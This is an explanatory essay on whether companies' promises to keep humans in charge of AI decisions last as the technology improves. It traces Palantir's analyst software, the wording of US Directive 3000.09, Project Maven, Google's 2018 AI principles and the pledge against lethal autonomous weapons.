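# Do company promises to keep humans in charge last as AI improves?

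## What companies promise when they say humans stay in charge

Companies that sell software for analysing intelligence, choosing military targets, policing or handling insurance claims have long told the public that people, not the software, make the decisions. The American data-analysis company Palantir, founded in 2003, has one of the longest records of such statements. Google, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and several drone makers have made similar ones. Governments use the same language. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in November, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the same principle.

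Many of the companies' statements are about as vague as the word "involve." Whether such a promise limits what a company later builds depends a good deal on its exact wording and on who, if anyone, can hold the company to it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot act until a person approves, and a *human on the loop* if it acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is overloaded or a radio link has failed, the first system does not act and the second does.

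Air defence is the usual example of a human on the loop. According to the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis often have a mode in which the computer picks targets and fires faster than any operator could. The mode helps against a salvo of missiles, but it also means a glitch can launch a weapon, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

*Decision-support software* gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action, and formally leaves the decision to a person. Examples include a program that gives insurance claims a fraud score and one that shows an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The software also determines what the person sees, so an officer who carefully examines every building on the first page of the list has made no decision about the buildings on page forty.

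### "A human makes the final decision"

Suppose an analyst works an eight-hour shift checking buildings that software has flagged as military targets. If she spends an hour on each, she can check eight. She has time to open the original drone footage, see how old it is, and call a colleague who knows the district. If she spends a minute on each, she can check 480, but she mostly reads the summary on her screen, so she is judging the software's account of the evidence. At two seconds each, she gets through 14,400 and can do little more than notice that the picture shows a building and the score is high. Or the screen may show a hundred buildings above a single button, and she may approve them all after opening three.

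No strike goes ahead without her in any of these cases, so she is in the loop and it is true that "a human makes the final decision."

An example with invented numbers shows how much the sentence leaves open. Suppose the software is wrong about one building in twenty, and the analyst catches eight in ten of its errors when she has an hour for each building but only one in ten when she has two seconds. In an eight-hour shift, she would approve 648 wrong buildings at the faster pace, compared with about one every twelve shifts at the slower pace.

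*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the problem of speed. Better software could plausibly make this bias worse, because a reviewer who has seen the program be right five hundred times in a row has little reason to open the footage for the next case. Her rejection rate doesn't show whether the check works, since a reviewer who never rejects anything may have excellent software or may have stopped looking. To find out which, somebody has to slip known errors into the queue and count how many she catches.

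### Where a promise sits, and who can enforce it

Companies make these promises in four forms. The loosest is a *design philosophy*, a company's public account of what its products are for and what they leave to people. Executives set it out in essays, interviews, letters to shareholders and testimony, and they can revise it by publishing something else. Customers can rarely sue over it unless they can show that a particular statement deceived them. Any pressure to keep to it comes from employees, investors, journalists and the legislators who heard the testimony.

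A *product default* is a setting the software ships with, such as one that keeps a strike request locked until a user of a certain rank approves it. This is a strong form of promise while the setting stands, because the program applies it to every user every time. But the seller can change the setting with an update, and a customer with administrator rights can often change it without telling anybody.

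The weapons company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each target. The drones' design and operating procedure required this step, even though the drones could work without it.

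A *usage policy* is the seller's own set of rules for what customers may do with the product. The seller can usually change these rules, and it normally enforces them itself by watching for violations and cutting off offenders. Both steps are harder with a military customer. A seller cannot easily watch what happens on a classified network, and *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models already deployed.

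A *contract clause* is the only kind of promise a company can't change without the other side's agreement. If either side breaks the terms, the other can go to court or walk away. The customer also has a say in what the clause promises. When Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The people the software is used on generally can't read or enforce such a clause.

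Companies also combine these forms. A contract may incorporate the seller's usage policy by reference, and the seller's obligations then depend largely on whether the reference covers the policy as it stood at signing or as the seller later amends it.

### Directive 3000.09

Much of the vocabulary in these promises comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country announced on fully autonomous weapons. Other countries had no agreed definition of their own, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the American definition spread widely in international debate.

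The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined an autonomous weapon system as a weapon which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In the revision of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the same phrase ends "by an operator". The main differences in wording are these:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
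|---|---|---|
| Intervention | "by a human operator" | "by an operator" |
| Weapons that a person can override | "human-supervised"; they act "without further human input" | "operator-supervised"; they act "without further operator input" |
| Scope of the definition | "This includes" supervised weapons | "This includes, but is not limited to" supervised weapons |
| Operator | a person who operates "a weapon system" | a person who operates "a platform or weapon system" |
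| Target selection | a "determination" that a target is to be engaged | an "identification" of a target for engagement |
| What testing must do | "ensure" that weapons work as intended | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Standard for people | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | unchanged |

Removing the word "human" from the definition changes very little. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text still defines an operator as a person. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, made the same point in *NOTEWORTHY* and judged the core of the definition unchanged. Both versions also count a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A company that promises a human on the loop may therefore be selling what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by ICRAC, a group that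 campaigns for robot arms control, made this point about the first version.

The definition of selecting a target changed from deciding to attack it in 2012 to identifying it for attack in 2023. Software can identify a target while a person still decides whether to attack it. The practical effect is probably small, because a separate definition keeps "the decision to select" targets with the operator in any weapon the department classes as semi-autonomous.

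Other edits to the directive had more effect. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but some defensive weapons are exempt. In 2012 the exemption covered supervised weapons defending bases and vehicles with people present. The 2023 text extends it to weapons that defend such a base over a network from somewhere else, and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so long as they target equipment and not people. Any one of four officials can now ask for a waiver in an urgent case, whereas the 2012 text named three officials jointly. Other changes tightened the rules. Engagements must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, and a weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms or targets change substantially.

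The directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged through all this. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise such judgment "over the use of force", which is much weaker than requiring a person to approve each shot. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack and releases it over a stretch of sea for two hours may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires.

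Senior officers have misread the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement, and General Mike Murray of Army Futures Command said something similar. Gregory Allen corrected both men in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He wrote that the directive does not ban any autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear anywhere in the department's policy.

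The appropriate level of human judgment has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level changes with the setting in which a weapon operates. This is a reasonable argument, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that hunts for vehicles near a town need different kinds of supervision, and a single fixed rule would fit one of them badly. But it also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that somebody has broken the standard. Promising to comply with Directive 3000.09 does not commit a company to keeping a human in the loop.

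The directive also doesn't cover most software that proposes targets. The 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a weapon that finds, tracks and prioritises targets by itself can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses which ones to engage. For example, a program at a headquarters could rank a thousand buildings, an officer could approve them in batches, and a pilot could drop an ordinary bomb on each, all without an autonomous weapon. The law of war would still apply, as would the department's 2020 AI principles, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require any test of the program or set a minimum time for the officer's review.

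It is not entirely clear which systems the directive covers. It leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary, so lawyers could argue about whether the term includes software wired directly to a launcher. Just Security finds it unclear how the policy would classify AI agents (systems that carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one) when they draw up courses of action for a commander. A week after the president ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary and asked about "AI-enabled decision support systems" as a category separate from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

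### Reasons behind a promise, and what can become of it

Two companies can promise the same human check for different reasons. A *capability-based promise* is a promise that people will decide because machines are not yet good enough. A *value-based promise* is a promise that people will decide however good the machine becomes, perhaps because somebody must answer for a death, or because a person denied a claim is owed another person's attention. One can usually tell them apart by asking what the company would do if its software began to make fewer mistakes than its customers' staff. The company could then remove the human without breaking a capability-based promise, whereas a value-based promise is meant to keep the human in place even then.

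Many statements give both reasons, or neither, so the company can decide later which kind of promise it made. Military practice has some of the same ambiguity. Just Security observes that armies often hold back from using autonomous functions because the technology still has limitations, such as vulnerability to hacking. There is no obvious reason for that restraint to continue once those limitations are gone.

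Five things can happen to a promise over time. A company has *kept* its promise if the original words still describe both its rules and its product. It has *narrowed* the promise if the words now cover fewer cases, much as the government directive's approval requirement has covered fewer defensive weapons since 2023. It has *reworded* the promise if it has replaced the original words with a commitment that is weaker or harder to check, as in the directive's change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence". It has *passed* the promise *to the customer* if it says that the buyer decides how much human control to apply. It has *dropped* the promise if it removes the words, or acts against them, without replacing them.

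The same promise can go through several of these in turn. Its wording can also stay the same while the analyst's time falls from an hour to two seconds. Strictly speaking, the company has then kept its promise, and the problem is that the wording never committed it to much.

### Gaps in the evidence

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is not public. Many military and police contracts are wholly or partly secret. Sellers rarely publish how often they have enforced a usage policy, and outsiders cannot see which settings a customer has switched off. Officials can also become less open over time. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review under Directive 3000.09. By January 2023, according to the campaigner Mary Wareham, the department was responding to the same question that it could not comment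 on specific weapons.

The cases that became public may also be unusual. Most surfaced because employees protested, a document leaked, a contract dispute broke out or a strike went wrong. Reporters have little reason to cover a firm that kept a modest promise for fifteen years, or a small vendor that deleted a line from its website. The known cases can show how promises change and under what pressure, but not what share of all such promises have lasted.

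## 2003 to 2016: Palantir and software for human analysts

Palantir started by taking a method for catching online fraudsters and offering it to intelligence agencies. Its co-founder Peter Thiel had earlier co-founded PayPal, an online payment company that organised criminals kept trying to rob. *Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on Palantir's software, reports the company's account that PayPal survived by giving its human investigators better tools, while competitors tried to automate the hunt for fraud. In 2004 Thiel funded a prototype for other kinds of investigation, built by a PayPal engineer and two Stanford graduate students. In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm associated with the US intelligence community, invested $2 million early on.

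The PayPal story comes from a company selling software for human investigators, so it is weak evidence that automation failed. Shyam Sankar, who joined as employee number 13 and later became chief technology officer, explained the company's reasoning in a TED talk, *The rise of human-computer cooperation* (2012, transcribed by the language-learning site HOPE English). He said software can learn to recognise a type of fraud from past examples, but clever criminals keep inventing new types, so computers alone would miss the few fraudsters who could ruin the business. Sankar thought terrorists adapted in much the same way. "There is no 'Find Terrorist' button," he told the audience, so people would have to look at the data themselves.

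### Licklider's "interim"

Palantir's engineers traced their approach to J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider described trying in 1957 to record his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six speech experiments into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

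He proposed that computers take over the preparatory work, such as testing hypotheses against data, running simulations and drawing graphs. They would also do some pattern-matching, but in a "clearly secondary" role. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations for which the program had no procedure.

Sankar repeated this division of labour in his talk and presented it as an alternative to artificial intelligence, whereas Licklider saw it as a stage on the way there. Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of what only people could then do, and he was happy with "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant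 thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also reads the paper as saying that the partnership might be temporary.

Licklider also described an arrangement that he did not consider a partnership. The designers of some large control systems had tried and failed to automate them fully, and the remaining operators mostly did what had proved "infeasible to automate". They were there "more to help than to be helped". The analyst who spends two seconds approving each flagged building is arguably in this position.

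### What the analyst did and what the software did

The early Palantir product was a long way from that. Accounts by Udekwu, by the co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and by Palantir itself in an undated essay for the policy site about:intel give roughly this sequence when put together:

1. Palantir's engineers installed the platform on the customer's own hardware and connected it to the customer's databases. The company did not collect the data itself.
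2. The engineers and the customer agreed on a data model, or *ontology*, which listed the kinds of thing the records were about. The software then turned documents and tables into persons, objects and events, with links between them.
3. The analyst chose a question and a place to start. The software pulled together what the databases held, hid what she had no permission to see, and drew the connections on her screen.
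4. She formed a hypothesis and used the software to test it, then kept, changed or abandoned it.
5. She decided what the findings meant and shared them with colleagues. The software kept a log of what she had done.

The founders had not planned to do much of the work in the second step. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar recalled that they had built the product assuming customers' data was already integrated, then found it was "a complete mess". Tools for joining up the data turned out to be more valuable than the analysis the company had set out to sell. This fits Licklider's log of his own working day quite well.

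One of Sankar's examples in the TED talk shows the division of labour in practice. In October 2007 coalition forces raided an al-Qaeda safe house in Sinjar, Iraq, and found about 700 forms that foreign fighters had filled in when they joined. Researchers scanned and translated the forms, then used software to explore them. They found that 20 per cent of the fighters came from Libya, against an earlier figure of 3 per cent, and that half of the Libyans came from a single town. They then used the same data to study the Syrian networks that moved the fighters to the border, and found that these charged Saudis far more than Libyans. The smugglers were apparently motivated by money, which gave the coalition a possible way to set al-Qaeda against them. The software made the comparison quick, but a person had to think of looking at the smugglers. Sankar did not say which software the researchers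 used, so the example is little evidence of how well Palantir's product worked.

The analyst using this product did much more than approve things. The software recommended no action and did very little until she asked. Her conclusions could still have lethal effects, since Lonsdale credits the software with helping special forces "neutralize thousands of adversaries", but other people decided whether to act on her findings.

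Keeping humans in charge could still mean needing far fewer of them. Sankar said that after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, better tools cut the work of finding which camps were likely to flood from 40 people over three months to three people over 40 hours. At 160 working hours a month, that is a drop from 19,200 hours of labour to 120.

Palantir called the obstacles in an analyst's way "friction". A 2011 company lecture was titled "Friction in the Machine: How Fluid Processes Allow Optimal Human-Computer Interaction", and Sankar told his TED audience that "minimizing friction turns out to be the decisive variable". Minimizing friction is sensible when it saves analysts from retyping names from a scanned form, but riskier when it leads them to accept a summary without opening the original document, because they might notice a mistake while checking. Udekwu argues that some friction between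 people and machines is necessary and productive. Palantir's early product mostly removed clerical friction, but a company that treats all friction as waste will find it hard to justify checks that slow analysts down.

### "At least for now"

Stephen Cohen, another co-founder, told a Stanford audience in *The Relationship of Man and Machine* (Cohen, 2013) that Palantir wanted to let people do the analytical reasoning that machines "can't seem to replicate". He said computers could not work out how to frame a problem, and were very bad at finding patterns unless somebody had already described the problem in enormous detail. In most analytical problems, he said, the facts were sparse and people connected them by intuition. He concluded that the right relationship between man and machine would respect what only man could do, "or just at least for now what only man can do".

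That makes it a capability-based promise, and Cohen was candid about it. He left open how long it might last, saying the limits on computers could be practical or theoretical, and he found the theoretical possibilities interesting. People would keep their role permanently if some kinds of reasoning are beyond any computer in principle, but only until somebody builds a better program if the limits are practical. Sankar was less guarded and said that computers don't detect new patterns and humans do, stating a claim about the machines of 2012 as a general truth.

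In about 2020, Lonsdale wrote that humans have a "comparative advantage" in creativity, intuition and holistic judgement. In the economic sense of that term, the argument could hold even if machines became better than people at everything. An agency with limited machine time would still gain by giving its staff the tasks at which they lagged least. But the argument depends on machine time staying scarce, and the tasks left to people needn't include the important decisions.

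Palantir also gave reasons that did not depend on the weaknesses of machines. In October 2013, John Grant wrote on the company's blog that its mission was to provide "technology that preserves the essential role of human judgment and individual responsibility". Responsibility is a value-based reason, so this is the best evidence that Palantir meant its early promise to outlast the weaknesses of the software. But in the same sentence Grant also warned against displacing "what already works", a practical reason that would no longer apply once something else worked better.

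Grant's post and several older ones were gone from Palantir's website by the time Udekwu finished the dissertation in 2017. Palantir may have removed them as routine tidying. In July 2017 the site still carried the sentence "We believe in augmenting human intelligence, not replacing it."

By their own accounts, the founders also set out to protect civil liberties. Stratechery quotes Sankar saying that the group wanted technology that would give the public both more privacy and more security, at a time when Americans were arguing over which mattered more. Palantir built some of this into its software, which could mask private data from government users and keep audit trails of what they did. The company later added a way for oversight staff with no programming experience to search those logs. These features were a stronger commitment than a speech, but outsiders could not see how customers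 used them.

These commitments also did not require a person to make decisions. Access controls determine who may see a file, and audit logs help an inspector find out later who looked, but a log can record a program's actions as easily as an analyst's. In its essay for about:intel, Palantir says analysts should remain human "for both practical and normative reasons", but its argument is mostly practical: adversaries work hard to evade detection, and models miss variables that nobody put in them. Palantir does not say in any of these statements what it would do if its software began to outperform its customers' analysts.

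### The freestyle chess story

Chess is one field where that happened, and it was Palantir's favourite example. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, described in a 2010 essay a match he played against Veselin Topalov in 1998, in which each man could consult a PC. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With them, the two drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

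In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that the one program to get that far without human help was then "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a lesser machine. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, playing as ZackS with three ordinary computers, won the tournament. Their ratings were about 1700 and 1400, roughly 1,000 points below some of their opponents. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and his own computers.

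Sankar described the result as "average men, average machines beating the best man, the best machine". But the winners were average only when they played unaided. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explained that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on. Each man then explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew the programs' habits well, including that the programs missed anything beyond their search depth. One of the men had played hundreds of practice games with the opening they used to win the final's only decisive game. At move 23 of that game, almost every program recommended a pawn move, but the two men moved the queen instead. Kasparov concluded that a "better process" could beat both stronger players and stronger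 machines.

The human advantage soon shrank. In April 2006 a team that relied on Hydra won the second tournament, and four programs playing alone reached the final. The organisers allowed more time per game at the next tournament so that the human players could contribute more. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that in June 2007 a program running on 32 processors without human help came first in a qualifying field of 112. Five of the ten qualifiers were programs playing alone, and ZackS came 54th.

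About half the entrants in 2007 let their programs play automatically. This caused technical problems, and the organisers considered requiring people to enter each move by hand. That rule would have put a human in the loop of every game without requiring them to think about the moves.

People still helped a little for some years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched a newer program's choices, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by the size of their errors.

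In a 2014 chess tournament, human-computer teams led programs playing alone by 53.5 to 42.5 after 96 games (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). The teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, helped somewhat by playing White more often. One private program on powerful hardware was level with them. Nickel found that people were still useful for choosing openings and for deciding between moves the programs rated equally, but that they also lost time and made slips, and some of them trusted the programs too much. In one game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several programs rated the resulting position as a draw, so he traded queens and drew. In a later test, one leading program took 80 minutes to give any sign that the queen move was better.

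By the 2020s there was hardly any advantage left to measure. In correspondence chess, players may use computers and can think about a move for days. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in the 120 games of the world final that ended that year, after setting aside a clerical blunder and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. The champion, Jon Edwards, denied that the best computers had simply prevailed, and in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) he called his long-term manoeuvres "computer checked but human inspired and directed". But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) he wrote that newer programs had made it very hard to win at all. The draws mean that whatever a person adds rarely changes the result. They don't prove that people add nothing, because two sides that both play almost perfectly will draw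 whoever chooses the moves.

So the story was already becoming outdated when Sankar told it in 2012, although teams still had a small lead. Humans may well keep their advantage longer in intelligence work. Kasparov called chess a "100 percent information game", in which both players can see everything, and contrasted it with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff. Like a poker player, an analyst faces hidden information and deception. Unlike a chess player, she also has to work out what the question is, which was Cohen's point about framing. But Kasparov also noted that programs were getting better at poker.

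Analysts are also in a worse position than the ZackS players, who could test their programs in hundreds of games and learn within hours where each one went wrong. Intelligence analysts often wait years to find out whether a judgement was right, and sometimes they never do. This makes it much harder for them to learn when to overrule the machine, which was the skill that won the tournament. Chess also differs from intelligence work in that nobody has to be held responsible for a bad move, so there was no reason to keep a human once the human stopped helping.

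Palantir's early software also differed from a chess program in that it left the analyst to think of what to try, whereas a chess program proposes and ranks moves. The company did not mention this difference in its talks. Palantir moved closer to the chess model with Foundry, a platform it was offering to businesses by 2017 and later used as the base for its government software. Sankar told Stratechery that such software could generate a set of possible decisions, play through the consequences of each, and let the human operator "select amongst them".

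## 2017 to 2019: Project Maven and the first written pledges

Project Maven began because the US military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. In his memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2017), he told the team to "augment or automate" the analysis of footage for the campaign against Islamic State. The software would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. The team would build it into existing military systems in 90-day sprints, then take similar tools to other kinds of intelligence.

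The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, describes how Cukor won approval. Work wanted a demonstration, so a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared, and that was enough to impress Work.

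According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor told a conference later in 2017 that people and computers would "work symbiotically", a description similar to Licklider's. He said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. An analyst who covers three times as much video has a third as much time for each hour of footage, unless she skips the parts that the software has not flagged.

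Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", because many tasks were not yet ready for it. This promise depended on the limits of AI at the time and covered only the near future. Breaking Defense (2017) similarly reassured its readers that Maven was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button".

### The first algorithms

The team met Work's deadline and had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017. The special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. With help from a Maven contractor, they later found that the software was sometimes useful for picking out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were wrong, according to Kraus's account of Manson's book.

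An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was much more positive, reporting "strong praise" from military users and a "frankly incredible success". Some users may well have been happier than the operators in Somalia. But Manson's account deserves more weight because she drew on hundreds of interviews, and people who worked on a project have little reason to invent a story about users unplugging it.

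The error figure covers only the objects that the software marked, not the people and vehicles it missed. It does show that the analyst had real work to do, because if she had accepted every detection, she would have been wrong more often than right. She would soon have learned to look for herself. Companies gave up very little by promising human review at this stage, since nobody could have used the software without it.

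The software also left the hardest judgement to her. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that in one early case Microsoft, another Maven supplier, had found sorting objects into subclasses too difficult and had settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Some objects were as little as three pixels across. The project had aimed to distinguish men, women and children, and experienced screeners could tell a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a basket of groceries. The law of war requires attackers to separate fighters from civilians, and the label "person" doesn't help them do that.

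Maven grew anyway, reaching more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. That year its algorithms were also analysing text, photographs, and video from security cameras and blimps.

### Google's explanation and the employees' objection

In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Maven. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the company's technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept (2018) quoted the same statement and described the project's first phase as automatically identifying cars, buildings and people so that analysts could make better-informed decisions.

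"Human review" was a fair description of the software, but "non-offensive" is harder to defend because it was a claim about what the customer would do with the results. Cukor had said publicly that the aim was to improve "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", and Work had asked for "actionable intelligence". An analyst can carefully review a flagged image and then pass it to someone planning a strike.

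Google's employees mostly objected to the work itself. Some had told Gizmodo that they were worried about helping the government improve drone surveillance. In April more than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that said "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Human review did not answer this objection, because people who don't want to contribute to drone strikes will object whether or not an analyst checks the images.

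Supporters of Maven argued that better intelligence would save lives. Cukor used this argument to persuade the leaders of Clarifai, a New York startup that also worked on Maven and had uneasy staff. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, although Maven played no part in the strike. His claim holds only if Maven, without the delay, would have recognised the victims as civilians and commanders would have listened. Neither is obvious, given how poor the early algorithms were at telling one person from another. But the general argument has some force, since software in the Somalia raid detected a person whom tired screeners had missed. A Google engineer who opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

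### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June 2018, it published a set of AI principles, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and products. They included four kinds of AI application that the company would not design or deploy:

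| What Google ruled out | What the wording still allowed |
|---|---|
| Technologies "likely to cause overall harm" | Risky projects whose benefits, in Google's own view, "substantially outweigh the risks" |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause injury to people or "directly facilitate" it | Technologies with a different main purpose, or with only an indirect part in an injury |
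| Surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms" | Surveillance within those norms, which Google did not list |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Technologies with a lawful purpose that a customer puts to an unlawful use |

The weapons clause was the firmest of the four because it did not depend on weighing benefits or on unnamed norms. But it may not have excluded Maven. Google could have kept the contract and argued that it complied, since the principal purpose of software that labels drone video is arguably to inform analysts. Whether such software "directly" facilitates an injury depends on how many people and steps come between the label and the missile strike.

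The company also said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a possible use, it said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for one customer. A military buying ordinary cloud computing would presumably face fewer questions than one ordering a targeting program.

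None of the four exclusions mentions human control. Google addressed that under a separate heading, "Be accountable to people", where it promised that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". As in Directive 3000.09, the word "appropriate" leaves the standard open. Google did not explain who would direct the AI, how closely, or whether the standard would relax as the technology improved.

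The two promises apply to different systems. The weapons clause forbids a gunsight that uses AI to help a soldier shoot more accurately, even though the gunsight is always under human control. A program that rejects insurance claims without human review is not a weapon, so only the weaker promise about human direction applies to it.

The weapons clause had another advantage. It didn't depend on how good AI was, because Google didn't base it on any flaw that better software would fix. A violation would also be clearer than with a promise of human review, which a company can technically keep while the review shrinks to a formality. But a refusal becomes harder to keep as the forbidden product becomes more valuable, and Google could change its principles whenever it liked. It had announced at the start a "willingness to adapt", and it removed the weapons pledge less than seven years later.

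### After Google left

After Google's decision, its algorithms continued to support Maven in the war in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Kraus reports that the Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them. This stopped only in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its work on Maven.

The principles covered what Google would "design or deploy", not algorithms that customers already had. So Google could keep its promise not to build weapons while the military used its code for almost two more years, part of that time without Google's involvement. The employees had got Google to leave Project Maven, but they had little effect on what happened in Afghanistan.

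Other suppliers were willing to do the work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that Palantir became the project's main industry partner. Palantir built the platform the military uses to view Maven's results, and Microsoft and Amazon supplied algorithms.

Microsoft and Amazon both publicly defended military work in October 2018. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on the company's blog that it would keep selling technology to the US military, and that if it withdrew it would lose its voice in the debate over how armed forces should use AI. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told a conference that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Smith's argument is partly reasonable, since a company can't press for safeguards as a supplier once it has withdrawn. But he committed Microsoft only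 to taking part in the debate, not to any particular safeguard.

### The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons

Six weeks after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, announced a pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Conn (2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed it, as had 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. The organisations included Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics. The individuals included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The Next Web (2018) also lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

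The signatories agreed that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine", as quoted in WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. They promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote that they were holding themselves to this standard because there were no international laws against such weapons, and they called on governments to create some.

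The word "never" makes this a value-based promise, and one of the clearest on record. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who helped to organise it, said that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies. That reason is slightly less secure than the promise itself, because someone might one day argue that a better machine does have the ethics.

The pledge was also narrow. Conn explains that it covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person with no human in the loop. It left out the drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could still supply software for drone strikes, as long as a person approved each one. The pledge was therefore compatible with Project Maven, which Google's employees had protested against.

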